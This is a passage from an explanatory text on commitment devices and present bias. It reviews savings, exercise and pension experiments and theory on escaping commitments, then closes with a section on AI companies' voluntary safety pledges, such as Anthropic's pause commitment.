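John tested these ideas in 2012 with a small bank in Mindanao, in the southern Philippines. The 913 people in the sample, 94 percent of them women, managed their household's budget and had a large expense coming up, such as school fees or house repairs. The bank's marketers helped them draw up a savings plan and offered them an ordinary account with 100 pesos in it. A typical plan was to save 2,400 pesos, slightly more than a household's weekly income, at 150 pesos a week.

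The marketers then offered a randomly chosen half of the sample an account that made the plan binding. (Another quarter could choose a locked account with the same terms as SEED, and the rest got no further offer.) A client who fell three instalments behind breached the contract, and the bank then closed the account, gave the penalty to charity and returned the rest. Clients chose their own penalty, which had to be at least 150 pesos, or 250 for larger savings goals. The first deposit had to cover this minimum, so the bank could always collect it.

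Of the 423 people who heard the offer, 159 signed, but 45 of them never paid the first deposit, which was due a week later. John counts only the other 114 as clients, so take-up was 27 percent. About 80 percent of the clients chose the smallest penalty allowed. Sixty-three clients (55 percent) breached, and 35 of those never made another deposit after the first. Clients who got through the first few weeks usually finished, and only ten breached after more than five deposits.

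The offer still raised average savings. By the date in their plan, people who had heard it had saved 429 pesos more at the bank than the group without a further offer, who had saved 27 pesos. The difference is after penalties and excludes two exceptionally large savers, who would have raised it to 585 pesos. People who had heard the offer were also about 12 percentage points more likely to have bought what they were saving for, which 41 percent of the group without a further offer had done. The average could rise this much despite so many breaches because the 51 successful clients saved the full amount they had planned.

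The clients who failed forfeited 11,370 pesos in total. Thirty-one of them lost everything in their account to the penalty, and nine more lost over half. John calculates that the successful clients could have covered these losses by paying 223 pesos each, about 8 percent of their average savings goal. If reaching the goal was worth more than that to them, the gains outweighed the losses, but nobody compensated the clients who lost money.

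The theory predicts that a partly naive person will choose the smallest penalty and then breach, but clients may have had other reasons for choosing it. Some may have taken the bank's minimum as a recommendation. Others may have wanted to find out whether they could save every week, and chose the smallest penalty in case they failed. That would have been an expensive way to find out, since most penalties came to about a day's wage, but not necessarily a mistake.

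### Whether the people who breached misjudged themselves

To test the theory more directly, John needed a measure of self-knowledge that didn't depend on whether people signed. She first offered people the same kind of choices between sooner and later payments that Ashraf and colleagues used for SEED, and about 17 percent showed present bias.

She also asked people to imagine that they had won ten vouchers for "dream restaurant nights", valid for two years, and to say how many they would ideally use in the first year and how many they would be tempted to use in that year. The difference shows how much temptation a person expects to feel. John treated present-biased people who reported a large difference as sophisticated, and those who reported little or none as naive or partly naive.

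Present bias alone did not predict who would open an instalment account. But present-biased people were about 7 percentage points less likely to open one for each additional voucher of temptation. Those who did open one chose a penalty more than 20 pesos higher for each additional voucher. Present-biased people with more temptation were also less likely to sign and then breach. The theory predicts all of these results.

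The evidence is thin, though. Only about 14 of the 63 clients who breached had shown present bias in the survey. The two parts of the measure were also unrelated, so present-biased people reported no more temptation than anyone else. They should have reported more if people had much insight into their bias. John suggests several reasons why they didn't, including that one part concerned money and the other restaurant meals. But one of the parts may also be a poor measure.

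Royer and colleagues found some support for the theory in their workplace experiment. Among 155 employees who were interested in using the gym but exercised less than they wanted to, those who gave themselves at least an even chance of reaching their exercise target in the coming month were about 10 percentage points more likely to sign the pledge. Their forecasts were surely too optimistic, because nobody in the unpaid group who made such a forecast reached the target. This evidence is only suggestive, since two other measures of overconfidence had no clear link with signing.

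John also looked for signs that clients regretted their choice. After the savings period, the bank invited them to order the instalment account again. The order wasn't binding but required a good deal of paperwork and a new savings plan. Of those who had breached, 71 percent declined, compared with 35 percent of those who had succeeded. Present-biased people who reported little temptation were especially unlikely to order it again.

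This suggests that many clients had learned that the account didn't suit them. Someone who had failed only because of an unlucky illness would have had good reason to try again, and clients who had suffered more emergencies were not statistically significantly less likely to reorder. But declining to reorder doesn't prove that taking the account was a mistake. Some successful clients may have had nothing more to save for, and some who failed may have been embarrassed. About 18 of the clients who breached wanted the account again. They may have thought they had been unlucky, or they may still have been overconfident.

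### How much of it was bad luck

Random emergencies probably didn't cause most of the breaches. If they had, roughly the same share of the remaining clients should have dropped out each week. Instead, 31 percent stopped immediately after the first deposit, and the dropout rate then fell sharply. In a survey at the end of the study, people reported emergencies such as illness, job loss and flood damage often enough to imply a 2.8 percent chance of one in any week. At that rate, about nine of the 114 clients would have had an emergency in their first three weeks, far fewer than the 35 who never made a second deposit.

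Emergencies are unlikely to explain so many immediate breaches, even if some clients were more prone to them and dropped out first. A large share of clients would have needed well over a 31 percent chance of an emergency each week, but the highest rate that anyone in the survey reported was 19 percent. Of the 63 accounts, 41 were already in breach when a tropical storm hit the region in December 2012.

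Bad luck probably explains more of the later breaches. A weekly chance of 2.8 percent adds up to more than one in three over a typical 16-week plan. Clients who reported more emergencies were also more likely to breach, although the link is statistically weak. No client used the contract's exemption for medical emergencies, deaths in the family and natural disasters.

Clients may also have misjudged something other than their self-control. Women with little say over household spending were more likely to breach but no less likely to open an account, so they may not have foreseen how hard it would be to set money aside every week. Overoptimism about income doesn't easily explain the breaches. People who opened accounts had overestimated their future income by more than those who refused, but the clients who failed had been no more optimistic than those who succeeded. Clients who lived further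 from the bank were also no more likely to breach.

Even a person who knows her own bias exactly could breach because of a small surprise like this. In the 6-and-8 example, she chooses a penalty of 1.2, which is only just enough, so if the task turns out to cost 6.1, she skips it and pays. But on this account, people with more self-knowledge should have been more likely to sign, and John found the opposite. She suggests that excessive optimism about income could still explain the full pattern if clients had also underestimated their present bias.

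## How people get out of a commitment after making it

One way out of a commitment is to breach it and accept the penalty, but there are often easier ways. People ask to change the terms, override a limit, falsely tell the referee that they succeeded, pay to be let off, or benefit when a government changes the rules. If any of these is easier than accepting the penalty, the penalty no longer determines how strong the commitment is.

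Take again the task that costs 6 on the day and brings a benefit of 8 later. A person with β = 0.6 needs a penalty of at least 1.2, paid on the day, to make her do it. Suppose that her contract has this penalty but the enforcer will waive it for 0.5. Doing the task feels like a loss of 1.2 and buying the waiver like a loss of 0.5, so she buys the waiver. In general, a commitment holds only if

cost of the cheapest way out ≥ cost of the task − β × benefit

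When the waiver is for sale, the contract still binds someone with β = 0.7, who needs only 0.4, but it doesn't bind anyone with a β below about 0.69.

A sophisticated person foresees that she will pay 0.5 and skip the task, so she refuses the contract or looks for an enforcer who won't sell waivers. A partly naive person has the same β but believes it is 0.7, so she thinks she will never want the waiver at that price. She signs, then pays for the waiver on the day of the task. These are the model's predictions, and the evidence for them varies with how people get out of the commitment.

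| Way out | Who has to agree | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Revising the plan | Whoever runs the scheme | Field experiment in Malawi |
| Overriding a limit | Nobody | Trial of phone limits, though not of the override itself |
| Misreporting | Nobody, or a lenient referee | Records of people who chose their own contracts |
| Buying a release | The other party to the contract | Mostly theory |
| A change in the law | The legislature | Pension releases in 2020–21, with no control group |

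### What Malawian farmers did with a second chance

*Revising Commitments* (Giné, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018) studied what people do when somebody unexpectedly lets them change a binding choice. In early 2010 the researchers interviewed 1,071 married couples who grew tobacco in central Malawi. Each spouse separately divided 2,000 kwacha (about $13, or roughly a month's wages) between two dates 30 days apart by placing 20 beans in two dishes. A bean was worth 100 kwacha on the earlier date and between 110 and 200 on the later one, depending on the round.

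The earlier date was the next day in five rounds and 61 days away in five others. People showed present bias if they put more beans on the earlier date when it was the next day than when it was 61 days away. The researchers carried out one of each couple's 20 choices, picked at random, and handed over vouchers with dates that they said nobody could change.

When a couple's selected choice concerned the distant dates, the researchers returned unannounced 2 to 16 days before the first payment. They reached 661 people, set out the beans as each person had first placed them, and asked them to divide the beans again. Sixty-five percent changed their choice, and of those, 64 percent moved at least four of the 20 beans.

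But only 52 percent of those who revised moved money to the earlier date, and the rest moved it to the later one. Out of every hundred people, about 34 moved money earlier, 31 moved it later and 35 left it alone. If changed needs, mistakes and a wish to please the visitors push people equally in both directions, present bias is needed to explain only the three extra people who moved money earlier. That estimate may be too low, because the moves to the earlier date were larger on average and many visits came too long before the payment for temptation to be strong. Still, it would be wrong to treat every revision as a lapse.

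There is better evidence that present bias caused some of the revisions. People who had shown it more often in their original choices later moved more money towards the earlier date. A typical difference in present bias (one standard deviation) went with a difference of about 60 kwacha in the amount moved. Chance could have produced such a link, because someone who places beans at random will sometimes put very few on the earlier of two distant dates, which looks like present bias, and will probably put more there next time. Giné and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring present bias only from choices that they didn't carry out.

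The link was clear only among the two-thirds of people who did not respond more strongly to the rate of return for distant dates than for near ones. The others may have expected their needs to change, for example because food runs short just before the harvest. People who plan for such changes can appear present-biased even if they never change their minds.

The timing of the visit is stronger evidence, because the researchers set it at random. People visited six days or less before the first payment moved about 125 kwacha more to the earlier date, about 6 percent of the money, than people visited further in advance.

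Deaths in the family and income shortfalls did not clearly predict revisions, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out large effects. Only about 2 percent of households had a death, and few expected any income in those months. The evidence against family pressure as a cause is stronger, because people whose spouse had preferred the earlier date, or who had many relatives in the village, did not revise much more towards that date than others did.

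The farmers didn't know they would get a second chance to choose, and revising was free. The experiment therefore can't show how many would have paid to revise, or how many would have refused a binding choice if they had expected to undo it.

### Overriding a limit on one's own phone

People can break some commitments without anyone's permission by tapping a screen a few times. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) recruited about 2,000 American adults to install an app that recorded their phone use over twelve weeks in 2020. A randomly chosen 60 percent could also use it to set a daily time limit for each app on their phone. They could change a limit at any time, but the change took effect only the next day.

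When someone reached an app's time limit, the phone blocked the app. Most people could then ask for more time, which Allcott and colleagues called snoozing. The researchers randomly gave some people the extra time immediately and made others wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, while a fifth could not snooze at all. Anyone could also switch off the limits permanently, and about 4 percent did.

Seventy-eight percent of people offered limits set some that restricted their use, and kept them into the final weeks. Average time on web browsers and five social media and video apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, and the effect faded only slightly. So a commitment can change behaviour even when most people can get round it. However, the surveys had guided participants through setting their limits, and Allcott and colleagues think the effect would have been smaller without this help.

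The 22-minute figure is an average over all five snooze conditions. Allcott and colleagues left comparing the conditions for a separate paper, so we can't tell from this result how much an easier override weakens a limit.

The model suggests that even a short wait could matter. Suppose that another half-hour of videos brings 6 in pleasure at once and costs 8 in tiredness the next day. For someone with β = 0.6, an immediate override is worth

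6 − 0.6 × 8 = 1.2

and she takes it. If she has to wait long enough for the pleasure to count as later too, the override is worth

0.6 × (6 − 8) = −1.2

and she leaves the limit alone. The delay costs her no money, but it makes her decide as she would have done in advance. The rule that new limits start the next day works in the same way.

The model doesn't specify how long the present lasts, so we can't use it to determine whether 20 minutes is long enough. In Malawi, people chose differently when the payment was a few days closer, even though none of them could have had the money that day. This suggests that temptation grows gradually as a reward approaches. If so, a two-minute wait might do very little to reduce it.

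### Reporting a success that didn't happen

Commitment websites often rely on users to report their own results. A person who has staked $100 on losing weight can keep the money by reporting a lower weight. The stake then motivates her no more than her dislike of lying does. If lying feels as bad to her as a loss of 0.5, a penalty of 1.2 is only as effective as a penalty of 0.5, just as it would be if she could buy a waiver for 0.5.

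Records from weight-loss contracts on stickK.com suggest that some people escape a commitment by misreporting their results. Users whose contracts didn't include weight verification claimed to have lost more than users whose contracts did. But users chose whether to have their weight verified, and the most confident may not have bothered, so the difference could reflect confidence rather than dishonesty. An experiment that assigned verification at random could separate the two explanations.

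A referee makes lying harder, but a friend acting as referee may waive the penalty out of kindness. One of the founders of stickK describes a weight contract with a friend from graduate school who missed his target and owed him $15,000. The founder says he took the money because none of their later contracts would have worked if he had refused it. He had a product to promote, but his reasoning is sound, since a person who is forgiven once may expect to be forgiven again.

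The two friends later ended their contract by mutual agreement, and the founder gained 15 pounds in the five months before he made another. His new contract put $1,000 at stake each week, with his co-founder Ian Ayres as referee and recipient. Ayres would give any money he received to charity, so he had nothing to gain from a false verdict.

Other schemes use strangers or tests. *DietBet* examines a weight-loss betting site that attracted nearly 40,000 people in seven months. Human referees reviewed several photographs of each player. CARES used a urine test, so the result did not depend on a friend's report. These methods make cheating harder, and the people who run them have less reason to be lenient than a friend.

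### Buying a release from someone who profits from it

Someone who makes a commitment and the person who would receive the stake can both gain by cancelling it just when it is needed. Suppose that the penalty of 1.2 in the example would go to a friend. If the penalty works, she does the task and he gets nothing. He would be better off accepting 0.5 to let her skip it, and when the day comes, she would rather pay that than do the task.

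Banks can also be tempted to release people from their commitments. *Breakable commitments* (Basu and Conning, 2016) models a customer who wants to spread her spending evenly over two future periods and is willing to pay a bank to hold her to that plan. When the first period arrives, she would rather spend more immediately, and the bank can make money by releasing her savings or lending her more. The bank will keep its original promise only if renegotiating would cost it more than it could charge her.

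In the 6-and-8 example, suppose a bank has agreed to make skipping the task impossible, and releasing the customer would cost it 0.7 in paperwork and lost reputation. On the day of the task, she would pay up to 1.2 to be released, so the bank could gain up to 0.5 by releasing her. A sophisticated customer foresees this and won't sign. A partly naive customer who believes her β is 0.7 expects to offer at most 0.4, which the bank would refuse. She therefore expects the commitment to hold, signs, and ends up paying for her release.

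A sophisticated customer can also ask for less. If she commits to half the task, with a cost of 3 and a benefit of 4, skipping it will be worth only 0.6 to her on the day, which is less than the bank's 0.7, so the commitment will hold. She gets half the benefit she wanted, but more than she would get from a promise the bank wouldn't keep. Basu and Conning (2021), in *Threats to Commitment*, find the same thing in their model of saving and borrowing. Customers who understand themselves perfectly save less or borrow more than they would like, as a partial concession to their future selves, because a stricter plan would lead to a costlier renegotiation.

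The bank loses business from this too, so it may want to limit its own freedom to renegotiate. It can do this by supporting regulation or by becoming a non-profit, which can't freely pay out its earnings and so has less to gain from releasing customers. Basu and Conning suggest that this helps explain why non-profits have been so common in microfinance, which is lending small sums to poor people. The non-profit lender that tested compulsory instalments in Mexico City fits this explanation, but a single example is weak evidence for it.

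If a lender's contracts aren't exclusive, becoming a non-profit won't help, because a rival can refinance the loan and take the profit that the first lender gave up. A savings lock has the same weakness, because a saver who can't touch her pension can still take on other debt, as some British workers did.

#### When the way out is part of the contract

A firm can also write the exit into the contract from the start. Gottlieb and Zhang (2021), in *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, show how this can exploit naive customers. In one of their examples, a customer with β = 0.5 believes that she has no bias. Her income over three periods totals 100. The firm takes all of it and offers her about 30 to spend in the first period, with a choice to make in the second:

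| Option | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|
| Stick to the plan | 0 | 185 |
| Switch | 30 | 9 |

She signs because she expects to stick to the plan, which would give her far more than she paid in. In the second period she can get the 30 immediately, so she switches. She ends up with about 68 in total, and the firm keeps 32. The firm could afford to promise 185 because it knew she would never collect it.

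Competition would force firms to give back this profit. Gottlieb and Zhang also find that the harm from present bias becomes small when the contract lasts for many periods, because the customer keeps putting off the lean period until the end and spends evenly until then. But this holds only if firms know her bias and can stop her from dealing with their rivals. If she can sign with several firms, none of them provides a commitment, however long the contract lasts. The harm also persists when the contract covers effort instead of spending, because she keeps postponing part of the work.

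Naive people may even seek out the contracts that are easiest to leave. *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (Balzer and Young, 2026) compares a loan with fixed repayments to one with a low minimum payment and the option to repay early. In the model, sophisticated borrowers take the fixed loan, while naive borrowers take the flexible one because they expect to repay early, and then make only the minimum payments. The worse the flexible loan is for naive borrowers, the more reason they have to learn about their own habits. Competition can still make the terms harsher, because lenders attract naive customers by promising benefits they won't use.

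None of these papers tests whether real customers behave like this. Basu and Conning report that borrowers renew more than 80 percent of payday loans, and that over 70 percent of new subprime mortgages on the eve of the 2007 crisis refinanced older ones. Their theory would predict frequent refinancing, but these figures don't show that the borrowers had wanted a lender to refuse them. The American payday borrowers who accurately predicted their borrowing can't have been very surprised by their renewals. A better test would offer savers the same locked account at two banks, only one of which could let them withdraw early for a fee. The theory predicts that sophisticated savers would prefer the bank that couldn't, and that partly naive savers wouldn't mind which they used but would later pay to get their money out.

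### When the government opens the lock

A saver can't pay her pension fund to release money that the law has locked, but a legislature can change the law for everyone at once. In 2020 Australia let people who said that the pandemic had hurt their work or income withdraw up to A$10,000 from their pensions by the end of June, and up to A$10,000 more by the end of the year. About three million people withdrew more than A$35 billion. Chile did not require savers to show any hardship. Between July 2020 and April 2021 it passed three laws that each let most savers withdraw a tenth of their pension and let people with very small balances withdraw everything. Savers withdrew roughly US$50 billion in total.

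Savers would probably have agreed in advance to some of these withdrawals. A pandemic that closes workplaces is a good reason to use savings, and a lock designed in ordinary times may not allow for one. Many Australians used the money for bills and debts. But spending also rose sharply in the weeks after people withdrew, and because the Australian scheme relied on people's own statements about their hardship, they could misreport it.

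Savers could withdraw money without paying a fee or persuading a bank. The main drawbacks were having to apply and getting a smaller pension, and a present-biased person gives little weight to the pension. We therefore can't tell from the high take-up how many people needed the money, or how the releases affected the commitment itself. After three releases in nine months, a Chilean saver might reasonably have expected a fourth and stopped thinking of the money as out of reach, but this is conjecture.

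### Telling a justified change of plan from a lapse

A commitment that no one could get out of would bind even people who have good reasons to quit. In the example, dropping the task is a lapse when doing it costs 6 but the right decision when doing it costs 9.

In principle, the price of leaving can separate these cases. A person with β = 0.6 does the task if its cost is no more than 4.8 plus the price of the cheapest way out. If that price is 3.2, she does the task whenever it costs less than 8 and skips it otherwise, which is what she would have wanted in advance. The right price is

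(1 − β) × benefit = 0.4 × 8 = 3.2

At a price of 0.5, she skips any task that costs more than 5.3, including many that are worth doing. At a price of 5, she does some that aren't worth doing. To set the right price, somebody would have to know both her bias and the benefit.

A notice period is cruder but doesn't require this knowledge. Suppose she must ask a day ahead to be excused. If the task will take an effort of 9, she still wants to leave a day ahead, since 0.6 × (8 − 9) is negative, and the notice period lets her. If it will take 6, she no longer wants to leave at that point, so she stays committed. A notice period fails if she twists her ankle on the morning of the task, so a contract also needs exceptions for emergencies, like those in SEED and John's instalment account.

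Requiring notice also means treating a person's patience when she plans as the right standard. Chatterjee and Garrett (2026) drop this assumption in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*. The borrowers in their model have no present bias, but their patience varies unpredictably. Some overestimate how patient they will be, and in the extreme case act exactly like fully naive present-biased borrowers. Others judge the odds correctly. Either kind may turn out less patient than they had hoped and borrow more. A lender who sees only the borrowing can't tell whether a borrower misjudged herself or knew her priorities might change. A strict contract might help a borrower who misjudged herself, but it could also stop one who judged correctly from borrowing when she had good reason to.

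In the Malawian experiment, the additional shift toward the earlier date in the last six days before the payment probably reflects temptation. Ordinary changes of mind should go in both directions, and a nearby payment shouldn't make them more frequent in one direction. But this pattern across the group can't show why any particular farmer changed their mind. A farmer who moved four beans to the earlier date three days before the payment may have given in to temptation, or may have had a sick child at home. To tell the difference, somebody would have to ask for the reason and check it, and the farmer would have to agree in advance which reasons count.

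## Whether strict commitments do better than loose ones

A strict commitment prevents more lapses than a loose one, but it also prevents more changes of course that a person has good reason to make. Usually nobody can check all of her reasons, so whoever designs the commitment has to decide how much freedom to leave her.

### A minimum with freedom above it

In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) used a model of saving to work out how much freedom a person should leave herself. She divides a sum of money between now and later. Her need for money now varies, and only she will know how great it is. She is also present-biased, so whatever her need, she will spend more now than she would have wanted in advance. Before she learns her need, she can rule out some ways of dividing the money.

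If a person's needs never vary, she should allow herself only the split between spending and saving that she prefers in advance. If she has no present bias, she should keep every option open. If she is biased and her needs vary, the best arrangement can be a minimum amount that she must save, with freedom to save more.

With no limit on her spending, a person with β = 0.6 spends like an unbiased person whose need is 1.67 times as great (1 ÷ 0.6). When she spends a moderate amount, nobody else can tell whether temptation or need is the reason. But some amounts are more than even her greatest possible need would justify, so allowing them only helps her give in to temptation. The best limit rules out those amounts and some smaller ones too.

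Suppose that she has $1,000 for this month and next. Call her need this month θ, and suppose that in advance she would want to spend a share θ ÷ (1 + θ) of the money now. In an ordinary month θ is 1, and she would want to spend $500. But θ is equally likely to be anything from 0.5, when $333 would be right, to 1.5, when $600 would. With β = 0.6 and no restriction, she would spend $625 in the ordinary month and $714 in the most expensive one. In the model, the best minimum satisfies

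θ* ÷ β = average of all needs from θ* upwards

where θ* is the need at which the minimum begins to bind. Here θ* is 0.643, because 0.643 ÷ 0.6 and the average of 0.643 and 1.5 are both 1.07. The minimum is what she would want in advance to save if her need were 1.07, which is $1,000 ÷ 2.07, or $483.

She can then spend at most $517, and she will reach that limit in six months out of seven. In the most expensive month she will be $83 short of what she needs. In return, she overspends by $17 instead of $125 in an ordinary month. With a milder bias of β = 0.8, the minimum falls to $444.

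Amador and colleagues found that a minimum is the only restriction she should want under many common patterns of need, and under nearly any pattern if her bias is mild. If extremely large needs are common enough, though, she may do best with no restriction. Ambrus and Egorov later corrected two of the paper's results in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*. They showed that the best arrangement can include a penalty that wastes money, even when her need is greatest. So an account she can open by paying a penalty can sometimes be better than a fixed minimum.

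The same trade-off arises for governments that tend to overspend but may face a real crisis. Amador and colleagues suggest that a simple cap on public spending could be the best rule. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Persistent Shocks* (Halac and Yared, 2014) extends the analysis to governments whose economic troubles last from one year to the next.

These are the best rules for someone who knows her own bias and cannot avoid the rule. In practice, people can misjudge their bias, refuse a strict account or put very little money into it.

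### A stricter lock that attracted more money

A stricter account doesn't always put savers off. In *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits to a Commitment Savings Account?* (2019), Beshears, Choi and colleagues gave 1,045 American adults $50, $100 or $500 each to divide between an ordinary account and one that locked the money until a date each participant chose, up to a year away. The researchers randomly assigned the locked account a 10 percent penalty for early withdrawal, a 20 percent penalty, or a ban on early withdrawals.

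When a locked account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, people put more into it the harder it was to withdraw money early. Some participants could divide their money among the ordinary account and two locked ones. They put twice as much into the account that banned early withdrawals as into the one that charged a 10 percent penalty for them.

This is better evidence of self-knowledge than take-up alone. A person might use a locked account to please the researchers, but that would give her no reason to put in more when the penalty was higher. Someone who had no present bias, or didn't know she had it, should have put in less, since a penalty could only cost her money.

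But when the locked account paid slightly more interest than the ordinary one, deposits hardly varied with the penalty. Beshears and colleagues think that the extra interest attracted people who didn't want a lock, and that higher penalties put these people off while attracting those who did. American retirement accounts also reward people for locking money away, through tax breaks, so a higher penalty might not increase total deposits there. Still, higher penalties didn't reduce average deposits in any version of the experiment.

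The experiment measured how people divided a gift, so it can't show whether a stricter account makes people save more of their own income. The lock may also have bothered people little, because both accounts paid 22 percent a year, according to slides by Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2012), and at that rate many people would have wanted to leave the money alone anyway.

### Vouchers and cash in Ugandan schools

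Karlan and Linden (2025), in *Loose knots*, found the opposite pattern in a savings programme for pupils aged about 12 to 14. They randomly divided 136 primary schools in eastern Uganda into three groups, one of which, with 58 schools, had no programme. At the other 78, pupils could put money into a locked metal box at the school, where it stayed until the end of term. A bank held the savings over the break, and pupils got them back at the start of the next term, on the same day that the programme held a small market at each school selling notebooks, pens and services such as practice exams. At 39 of these schools pupils got their savings in cash to spend on anything, and at the other 39 they got a voucher that they could spend only at the market.

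The stricter voucher version deterred few pupils from saving but more than halved the amount saved. Roughly 46 percent of pupils at the cash schools said they had saved with the programme, compared with about 40 percent at the voucher schools. In 2011, the second year, deposits averaged about 3,250 shillings ($1.15) per pupil at the cash schools and 1,390 shillings (50 cents) at the voucher schools.

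Pupils at both kinds of school had to wait until the next term for their money, so the voucher added only a restriction on what they could buy. This may explain why strictness reduced deposits in Uganda but increased them in the American experiment. Beshears and colleagues suggest that people may value being kept from their money but dislike being told what to spend it on.

Karlan and Linden point to a similar result from Kenya, where Pascaline Dupas and Jonathan Robinson (2013) compared a savings box that the owner could open with one whose key somebody else kept. Restricting what people could buy with their savings reduced deposits, but Karlan and Linden report that a soft commitment led people to spend substantially more on preventive health care.

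Voucher savers also had to trust the market to sell decent goods at fair prices. Karlan and Linden doubt that mistrust explains much of the difference in deposits, because mistrust should have faded by the second year and the difference did not.

Larger deposits did not improve pupils' education on their own. In 2011 Karlan and Linden also arranged meetings for parents at half of the schools in each programme group, to explain how the programme could help families pay for schooling. Only the cash schools with these meetings did better than the schools without the programme. Their pupils had more school supplies and scored 0.10 standard deviations higher on tests, with gains in grammar and reading but not in maths. Pupils at the cash schools without meetings had saved about as much but were no better supplied. With the looser commitment, families seem to have needed some encouragement when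 they decided how to spend the money.

The test-score result is less certain than the difference in deposits. Only one of the programme's four versions raised scores, and the evidence for that gain is weak once corrected for the number of comparisons. Karlan and Linden also registered the study more than two years after it ended, so they had not committed in advance to a particular comparison.

Pupils given vouchers could spend their savings only on education, yet they ended up with no more school supplies than pupils outside the programme. The sums may have been too small to matter, or families may have spent less of their other money on supplies, which a restriction on one account can't prevent.

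### A duty to deposit or a lock on withdrawals

John's experiment in the Philippines compared an instalment account, which required regular deposits, with a locked account that, like SEED, only blocked withdrawals.

| | Instalment account | Locked account |
|---|---|---|
| Take-up | 27% | 42% |
| Effect of the offer on savings at the bank | +429 pesos | +148 pesos |
| Effect on buying the planned item | +12 points | +13 points |
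| Effect on borrowing to buy it | +4 points (possibly chance) | +12 points |
| Clients who made only the opening deposit | 31% | 79% |
| Clients who completed the plan or reached the target amount | 45% | 5% |

More people took the locked account, perhaps partly because it required an opening deposit of only 100 pesos, compared with at least 150 for the instalment account. But offering the instalment account raised savings almost three times as much. If each offer affected only the people who took it up, savings rose by 1,392 pesos per client with the instalment account and 303 pesos per client with the locked one. The small effect of the lock is unlikely to be due to chance, because it was 33 pesos a month for each person offered the account, close to the 34 pesos for SEED.

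People in both groups were more likely than the comparison group to buy what they had planned to save for, but those offered the locked account, the looser of the two contracts, more often borrowed to do it. John suggests that signing either contract made people feel bound to buy the item, but only the instalments helped them pay for it themselves. Moneylenders in the area charged high rates, so the extra loans may have been the most expensive consequence of the looser contract.

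With each account, 15 percent of the people who heard the offer lost money or risked losing it, but the amounts were larger with the instalment account. The 63 instalment clients who breached paid penalties of between 150 and 300 pesos. Of the 39 people with the locked account who had chosen a target amount, about 33 never made another deposit. Their 100 pesos stayed locked, and they could get the money back only by saving up to the target before the bank's fees for inactive accounts used it up.

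The difference in savings makes sense, because a lock protects only money already deposited. The Americans in the penalty experiment had their money in hand and only had to decide where to put it. John's clients had to set aside each deposit from their weekly income, so a duty to deposit was more useful to them. That duty resembles the minimum in the theory, although the theory assumes that people can't break the rule, and more than half of John's clients broke theirs.

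Farmers, like the American participants, can lock up a large sum at once when they sell a crop. In Malawi, Lasse Brune and colleagues offered some tobacco growers an ordinary account for their harvest money and others both an ordinary account and a locked one. Beshears and colleagues report that farmers offered both saved more than those offered only the ordinary one. But John puts take-up of the locked account at 5.5 percent. If that figure is right, either the lock had a very large effect on the few who used it, or the offer also changed what other farmers did.

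### Emergency exits that nobody used

A strict contract can allow exceptions for some good reasons to break it, if the client proves them. SEED and John's accounts both did this for emergencies such as a death in the family, but nobody used these exceptions in the first six months of either study.

In John's final survey, 45 percent of people reported at least one emergency in the previous six months, although some kinds, such as losing a job, wouldn't have qualified for the exemption. For many clients, a claim probably wasn't worth the trouble, since the typical locked account held only the opening 100 pesos. Instalment clients had more reason to claim, because an accepted claim would have spared them the penalty. Some may have forgotten about the exemption or felt too embarrassed to ask for it.

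*Subsidies versus mental accounting nudges* describes a trial of mobile-phone accounts in which households saved to have their toilet pits emptied. They could get their money back by phoning during office hours. People made little use of this exit either, with only one withdrawal made this way.

Americans use the exits from their retirement accounts much more. They normally pay a 10 percent penalty if they withdraw money before the age of 59½. For some accounts, the law waives the penalty in cases such as disability, large medical bills, the cost of higher education and up to $10,000 towards a home. Beshears and colleagues cite 2010 figures showing that, for every dollar households under 55 paid into retirement accounts, they withdrew 20 cents with a penalty and another 21 cents without one. These accounts hold far more money than a Philippine commitment account, and the exemption for buying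 a home doesn't require an emergency. So the lack of claims in the Philippines is no reason to expect people to leave an exit unused when it would give them access to a lot of money.

John's instalment account also gave clients some slack without requiring a reason. They could fall two instalments behind and catch up for a fee of 10 pesos, or pay ahead in a good week. Someone with an irregular income could miss every other week and pay double the next time. This probably suits poor households better than a list of emergencies, because a slow week at a market stall wouldn't be on the list and would be hard to prove. But a present-biased client can use the slack to put off paying, and will then have to find more money at once.

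In their second experiment, Beshears and colleagues tried a third kind of exit. People could withdraw money from an account early only if they declared a financial emergency. People who have an emergency lose nothing by declaring it, and only a dislike of lying stops others from doing the same.

An exit may also help people who never use it, by making them more willing to sign. SEED and John's trial can't test this, because every client had the same exemptions. A bank could test it by offering the same account with and without exemptions. It could also remind clients of the exemptions when they miss a payment, which would show whether people who breach have a good excuse they never thought to give.

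## What AI developers have done with commitments they set themselves

The companies that build the most capable AI models have also made promises about their own later decisions. Each company is an overseer because it has the authority to restrict, approve or stop its own systems. Voluntary binding means that an overseer adopts a rule meant to limit its own later decisions, though no law requires it to.

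Most of these promises would not meet Bryan and colleagues' definition of a commitment device, which excludes arrangements meant to influence other people. AI companies wanted their promises to influence rivals, customers and governments. But like someone trying to save money or quit smoking, they have to keep a rule when following it is harder than it was when they made it.

| Promise | Who could change it | Position in early December 2026 |
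|---|---|---|
| Anthropic would pause training if its safeguards fell behind (2023) | Anthropic | Dropped in February 2026 |
| OpenAI would not release or develop dangerous models without safeguards | OpenAI's management | In force, with an exception for when a rival takes more risk |
| Commitments to the White House (2023) | Each company | Researchers' scores range from 13% to 83% |
| Outside evaluators would get access like an employee's (September 2026) | Each company | Anthropic has given it to one team; OpenAI has given less |
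| White House accord on audits and controls (September 2026) | The signatories | First deadline is 31 December |

None of these promises carried a fixed penalty. A company that broke one risked bad publicity, the loss of its staff's trust, and perhaps legal trouble if it had misled the public. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts.

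### The pause that Anthropic promised

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to protect it better against misuse and theft. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models advance faster than the safeguards. The word "implicitly" left some room for argument, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, also describes this as a commitment to pause.

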